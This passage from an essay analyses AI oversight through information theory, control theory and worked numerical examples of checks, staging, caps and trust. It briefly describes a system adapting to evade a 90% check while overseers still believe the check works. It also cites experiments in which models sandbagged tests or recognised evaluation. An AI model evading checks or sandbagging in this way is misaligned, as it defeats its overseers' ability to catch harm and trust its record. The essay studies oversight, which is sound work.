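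The simplest example is a switch that is equally likely to be at 0 or 1. The controller's task is to set it to 0, and it can flip the switch or leave it alone. Without a sensor, neither action removes any uncertainty. A perfect sensor provides one bit of information, which lets the controller remove all the uncertainty. If the sensor is wrong 10% of the time, the switch ends up in the wrong position equally often, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The sensor provides 0.53 bits in this case, and the controller removes 0.53 bits of uncertainty, which is exactly the limit.

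The proof treats a feedback controller as a blind one that starts with less uncertainty. Once the controller has a reading, it acts blindly on the states that are still possible, and that action removes at most ΔH_open^max of the remaining uncertainty. The final uncertainty is therefore at least H(X|C) − ΔH_open^max. Subtracting this from the initial uncertainty H(X) gives the theorem, because H(X) − H(X|C) is the mutual information.

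If the controller learns nothing, I(X;C) is zero and feedback can do no better than the best blind action. This limits how much uncertainty the controller can remove, which is not the same as how much harm it can prevent. Even without information, an overseer can remove all uncertainty about which proposal will go ahead by refusing every one. An uninformed overseer can therefore still keep control, but the theorem implies that all of it must come from a rule fixed in advance.

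The same conclusion holds for average harm. If an overseer's verdicts are unrelated to which actions are harmful, the overseer is in effect choosing at random between approving and refusing. On average, it can't do better than always approving or always refusing, whichever of those is better.

### A thousand proposed actions

Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. One overseer's check is right 90% of the time for both good and harmful actions. Another overseer decides by tossing a coin. In the last column of the table, each good action that goes ahead adds 1 and each harmful one subtracts 20.

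| Rule | Good actions approved | Harmful actions approved | Harmful share | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 900 | 100 | 10% | −1,100 |
| Use the 90% check | 810 | 10 | 1.2% | 610 |
| Toss a coin | 450 | 50 | 10% | −550 |
| Refuse everything | 0 | 0 | none | 0 |

The coin leaves the harmful share at 10%, the same as without a check. Its net value is always halfway between those of the two fixed rules, so one of those rules is at least as good. This supports the premise that an overseer needs information to beat a fixed rule.

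How accurate a check has to be depends on how much a harmful action loses. If the loss is 100 instead of 20, the 90% check gives a net value of −190, so refusing everything is better. If the loss is only 5, approving everything gives 400, which is still less than the 760 from using the check.

### How often checks provide no information

The lack of a guarantee does not show that no feasible check is informative. Most of the limits from complexity theory rule out protocols that work for every instance of a problem, but an overseer may still have weak but useful evidence about the instance at hand.

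However, it may not be worth much. A check that is right 60% of the time approves 540 good actions and 40 harmful ones, so 6.9% of the approved actions are harmful. It provides about 0.01 bits of information per action in this example, compared with about 0.21 for the 90% check. With a loss of 20 for each harmful action, the 60% check has a net value of −260, which is worse than refusing everything.

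Several weak checks can add up to a strong one, but not if they share a flaw, as the five safety tests in the earlier example did. *Thermodynamics of feedback controlled systems* (2008) derives the general rule that a further measurement reduces uncertainty only by the new information it provides, so correlated measurements can't reduce it more than independent ones.

A check can also lose its value once a system adapts to it. The 90% check misses 10% of ordinary harmful actions. Suppose the system learns what these missed actions have in common and proposes only harmful actions of that kind. All 100 then pass, along with 810 good ones. About 11% of the actions that pass are harmful, which is slightly worse than with no check. An overseer who measured the check's accuracy before the system adapted would still believe it was 90%.

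When a person checks an AI system's answer, seeing that answer first can reduce the information the person adds. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 experiment in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI. A reviewer who just follows the system's recommendation adds no information. The paper suggests making reviewers record their own judgement before they see the system's, requiring reasons for agreement as well as disagreement, and auditing some of the cases where they agreed with it. These steps take time that an organisation may have hoped to save.

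A controller can also have information and fail to use it well. Touchette and Lloyd give an example in which a controller tries to bring a varying quantity to zero, using a sensor whose errors are typically as large as the quantity itself. If the controller subtracts the whole reading, the quantity varies as much as before, and the sensor's half a bit of information is wasted. If it subtracts half the reading, the variance falls by half and the controller uses all the information. Similarly, an overseer with a weak check may do better to approve a small trial than to approve or refuse the whole plan.

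The premise is strictly true for some decisions, such as an unprecedented act whose good and bad versions look identical beforehand. It is nearly true for a larger group of tasks, because the available checks are too weak for the stakes or would stop working once a system adapted to them.

### When fixed rules work

A fixed rule can approve some actions and refuse others based on anything the overseer can see, such as the kind of action, its price, or whether somebody can undo it. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, say that controlling an automated system requires either limits defined in advance or human judgement in real time. They mention fuel injector pumps, which work too fast for a person to supervise. Engineers define the limits beforehand, which works because they understand the pump and the situations it will meet.

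An AI agent with internet access will meet situations that nobody listed. Manheim and Homewood say that it is impossible to design controls to limit failures if the context changes or the range of actions is unbounded. An overseer can respond by making the agent's situation more like the pump's, or by finding another source of information.

Refusing everything also stops being a safe fallback if the system gets worse when nobody acts. Touchette and Lloyd simulated a chaotic system in which small differences grew by about 73% at each step, whichever available action was taken. A rule that acts without measuring such a system can't keep it near a target. A controller can hold the system within a given range only if, at every step, it measures the system's position at least 1.73 times as finely as that range. A power grid or an epidemic can behave this way for a while, and an overseer of an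 AI system that manages one needs a steady supply of information.

### What the overseer can do instead

The most cautious choice is to permit only actions that somebody can check. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes delegating a task only when its result can be checked precisely. If a task is too subjective, costly or complex to check, the person or system delegating it splits it until each piece can be checked. In Ashby's terms, this reduces the variety of disturbances, so the overseer needs to make fewer distinctions.

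The rule excludes useful work. If 400 of the 1,000 actions have no check and a tenth of those 400 are harmful, refusing them all prevents 40 harmful actions but also 360 good ones. Splitting a task can also hide a problem that involves several pieces, as when two clauses of a contract are each reasonable but contradict each other. An organisation may not keep to the rule for long. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI agents, warns that organisations under pressure to be productive tend to delegate more and more.

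If nobody can check the result, an overseer may still be able to inspect the process. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (Janssen, 2026) describes two AI agents in one company. One is allowed to read confidential documents about a deal, and the other is allowed to send messages to the trading desk. An ordinary log lists each agent's actions, all of them permitted, but an overseer can't tell from it whether confidential information reached the traders. The overseer can tell if the log also marks which documents are confidential and records where the information in each message came from.

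Inspecting the process gives the controller a new sensor, which raises I(X;C) in Touchette and Lloyd's theorem, but even an honest and careful process can produce a bad plan. Janssen limits his claim to questions of fact about particular events and excludes evaluative ones such as fairness. He also notes that a detailed record can be false. His planned experiment with expert panels has no results yet. Tomašev and colleagues write that monitoring a process takes more resources than checking a result, and that a model's written reasoning doesn't always match what happens inside it.

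Where harm shows up early, the overseer can act in reversible stages. Suppose a company tries each of the 1,000 actions on 1% of its customers, then on 10%, then on half. Each trial independently has a 50% chance of exposing a harmful action, which the company then reverses. About an eighth of the harmful actions reach every customer, so about 1.4% of the fully deployed actions are harmful. This is almost as good as the 90% check, and the company keeps all 900 good actions. In Ashby's terms, reversal works because one response, "undo", restores the same outcome after many different disturbances, and each stage also gives the overseer new information.

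Staging delays the good actions and exposes some customers to the harmful ones. It doesn't help when the harm appears only after the last stage, as it would with the research policy. Taking a task back from an AI system also requires people who can still do it. Chin and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which some participants practised fraction problems with an AI assistant and then lost access to it without warning. Those participants solved 57% of the test problems, compared with 73% for people who had never had the assistant.

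Sometimes the overseer can't identify the harmful actions but can limit how much harm each one does. In the example, approving everything is worthwhile as long as a harmful action loses less than nine times what a good one gains. A bank could enforce such a limit by capping the size of each payment. Tomašev and colleagues suggest value caps for agents with little record of reliability, and permissions that expire when a task ends. In Ashby's terms, a cap is a form of buffering, like the thick walls of a room.

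A cap rules out large gains as well as large losses, and small losses can add up. Ten thousand payments of up to £100 each can lose £1 million, so the bank also needs a limit on the total. Telukunta and colleagues propose a more flexible limit, which gives an agent more autonomy when its decisions are good and less when they get worse. But this requires someone to measure the quality of the decisions, and the overseer can't do that here.

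The remaining option is to trust the agent. If only 1 of the 1,000 actions were harmful, approving everything would mean that 0.1% of approved actions were harmful, a much lower share than the 90% check achieves when 100 are harmful. In Ashby's terms, the agent has become part of the regulator, because it removes most bad actions before anyone else sees them. Chin and colleagues compare this to a shepherd who controls a flock without commanding each sheep, because a dog does the herding and the shepherd's task is to know the dog.

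Evidence about an agent mostly comes from work that people can check. If an agent completes 1,000 such tasks without a failure, the overseer can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than 0.3% of tasks like them. This record is weak evidence about other kinds of tasks. Tomašev and colleagues also point out that an agent could build a good reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk work. For a new AI system, much of the evidence comes from its safety assessment, which is hard to verify. If the overseer is wrong to trust the agent and has no other protection, nothing prevents the harm.

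### How patients manage

People already depend on services they can't judge. A patient who recovers after an operation usually can't tell whether they needed it, and patients can die despite the best possible care. The economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni named such services "credence goods" in 1973. Car repairs are another example, since a driver may never learn whether the replaced part was worn out.

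Medicine combines all the methods above. Examinations with known answers help decide who may practise. Hospitals keep records that let other doctors review how a colleague reached a decision. Doctors often start with a low dose or a treatment they can stop. Many countries restrict doctors from selling the drugs they prescribe, which removes one reason to prescribe too much. Patients can also get a second opinion, which is most useful when the second doctor hasn't seen the first one's conclusion.

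Randomised trials add information that no individual patient could have. The premise that no fixed rule gives an acceptable result is therefore too strong for repeated decisions. A rule such as "give this drug to patients with these symptoms" can be very good, even if nobody can verify any individual use of it. Developers can test an AI system's repeated decisions in the same way, but not one-off decisions such as the research policy.

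In medicine, too, formal checks can fail in practice. Tomašev and colleagues describe the "authority gradient", a term from aviation for differences in experience and rank that stop people from speaking up. A junior doctor may notice a senior colleague's mistake and say nothing. Someone who supervises an AI system that is nearly always right could easily become just as reluctant to speak up. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), overseers need the authority, skill and willingness to intervene, and a correct understanding of the situation. An overseer who lacks any of these cannot make use of the information they have.

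### Stakes and checkability

The last premise is that oversight matters most for tasks that are hard to check. Tomašev and colleagues treat how critical a task is and how easy it is to verify as separate properties, and examples of every combination are easy to find.

| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| High stakes | Whether a prescribed dose is above the safe maximum; whether a backup restores a hospital's records | Whether a new AI system is safe to deploy; whether a 20-year research policy will make a country more productive |
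| Low stakes | Whether a list is in alphabetical order; whether a word fits a crossword | Which of two logos is more appealing; which poet wrote an unsigned poem |

Many critical tasks are in the top left cell, so high stakes don't make a task hard to check. One job can also belong in more than one cell. A pharmacist can confirm in seconds that a dose is below the maximum, but whether the patient should take the drug at all may remain uncertain for years.

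The best argument for the premise is that good checks remove errors from the tasks they cover, so a growing share of the remaining errors is in tasks without good checks. People's habits can make this worse. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) cites experiments in which people relied more on AI for harder and less predictable tasks, even when the AI was less accurate on them. It also cites findings that people check less carefully when work is complex or time is short.

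Huang and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't require anyone to be careless. In their model, a worker can do a task by hand, delegate it to an AI system, or delegate it and check the result, and chooses whichever option is best for the worker. In the paper's example, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The worker gains 8 from success and loses 6 from failure, while the employer gains 14 or loses 12. The employer also bears 30% of the burden of the worker's effort.

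Suppose doing the task by hand costs the worker 2.5 in effort. The average results are then as follows.

| What the worker does | Value to the worker | Value to the employer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the task by hand | 2.0 | 6.8 |
| Delegates without checking | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Delegates and catches 70% of the AI's errors | 4.5 | 9.3 |

A worker who is good at checking chooses the last row, which is also best for the employer. A worker who is bad at checking finds it isn't worth the effort and delegates blindly, which leaves the employer worse off than before the AI arrived. Huang and colleagues prove that a tiny difference in checking ability can also switch a worker from doing a task entirely by hand to delegating it entirely. So as tasks get harder to check, human effort may disappear abruptly rather than gradually.

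Whether the premise is true depends on what "matters most" means. Suppose a hospital's AI system makes 100 dosing errors and 20 errors in choosing treatments each year, and every error that gets through harms one patient. Checks catch 99% of the dosing errors and 20% of the treatment errors, so 1 dosing error and 16 treatment errors get through. Each year, 99 more patients would come to harm if the hospital stopped checking doses, compared with 4 more if it stopped checking treatments.

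Existing oversight therefore matters most for the doses. But raising the share of treatment errors caught from 20% to 30% would protect 2 more patients, while a perfect check on doses would protect only 1 more. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) uses the term "oversight gap" for the difference between the oversight a process needs and the oversight it gets. In this hospital, the gap is mostly in the choice of treatments. The premise is right about where improvements would help most, if anyone can find them, but it doesn't justify neglecting checks that already work.

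### The comparison with human experts

Another reply to the objection is that human experts pose the same problem. Nobody can verify a minister's own 20-year research policy either. If ministers choose harmful policies 15% of the time and an AI system would do so 10% of the time, refusing the system's advice because nobody can check it leads to more harm. So the objection is a poor reason to prefer a person's unverifiable judgement to a machine's.

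This reply is strong when an AI system would make about as many decisions as the person it replaces, with similar consequences, but weaker when one system replaces many people. Suppose each of 1,000 doctors has an independent 1% chance of holding some dangerous false belief. About 10 will hold it, almost certainly fewer than 30, and their colleagues have a chance to notice. If all 1,000 instead use the same AI system, which also has a 1% chance of holding the belief, the average amount of bad advice is the same, but there is a 1% chance that every doctor gives it, leaving no colleague to disagree.

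People also know more about each other's motives than about those of an AI system. Tomašev and colleagues think most current agents have no hidden agenda, but they cite experiments in which models deliberately did badly on tests or recognised that they were being tested. Such behaviour would make a system's record less reliable as evidence for an overseer deciding whether to trust it.

The renewed objection applies in full when no check is informative, nobody can limit or reverse the effects, and refusing is also dangerous. One possible case is a company deciding whether to deploy a far more capable AI system when a rival is about to deploy its own. If the company waits, the rival's system might just arrive first, and nobody can verify that system either. The two companies could reduce the danger of waiting by agreeing that both will wait, since each could check whether the other was keeping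 the agreement far more easily than whether either system was safe.
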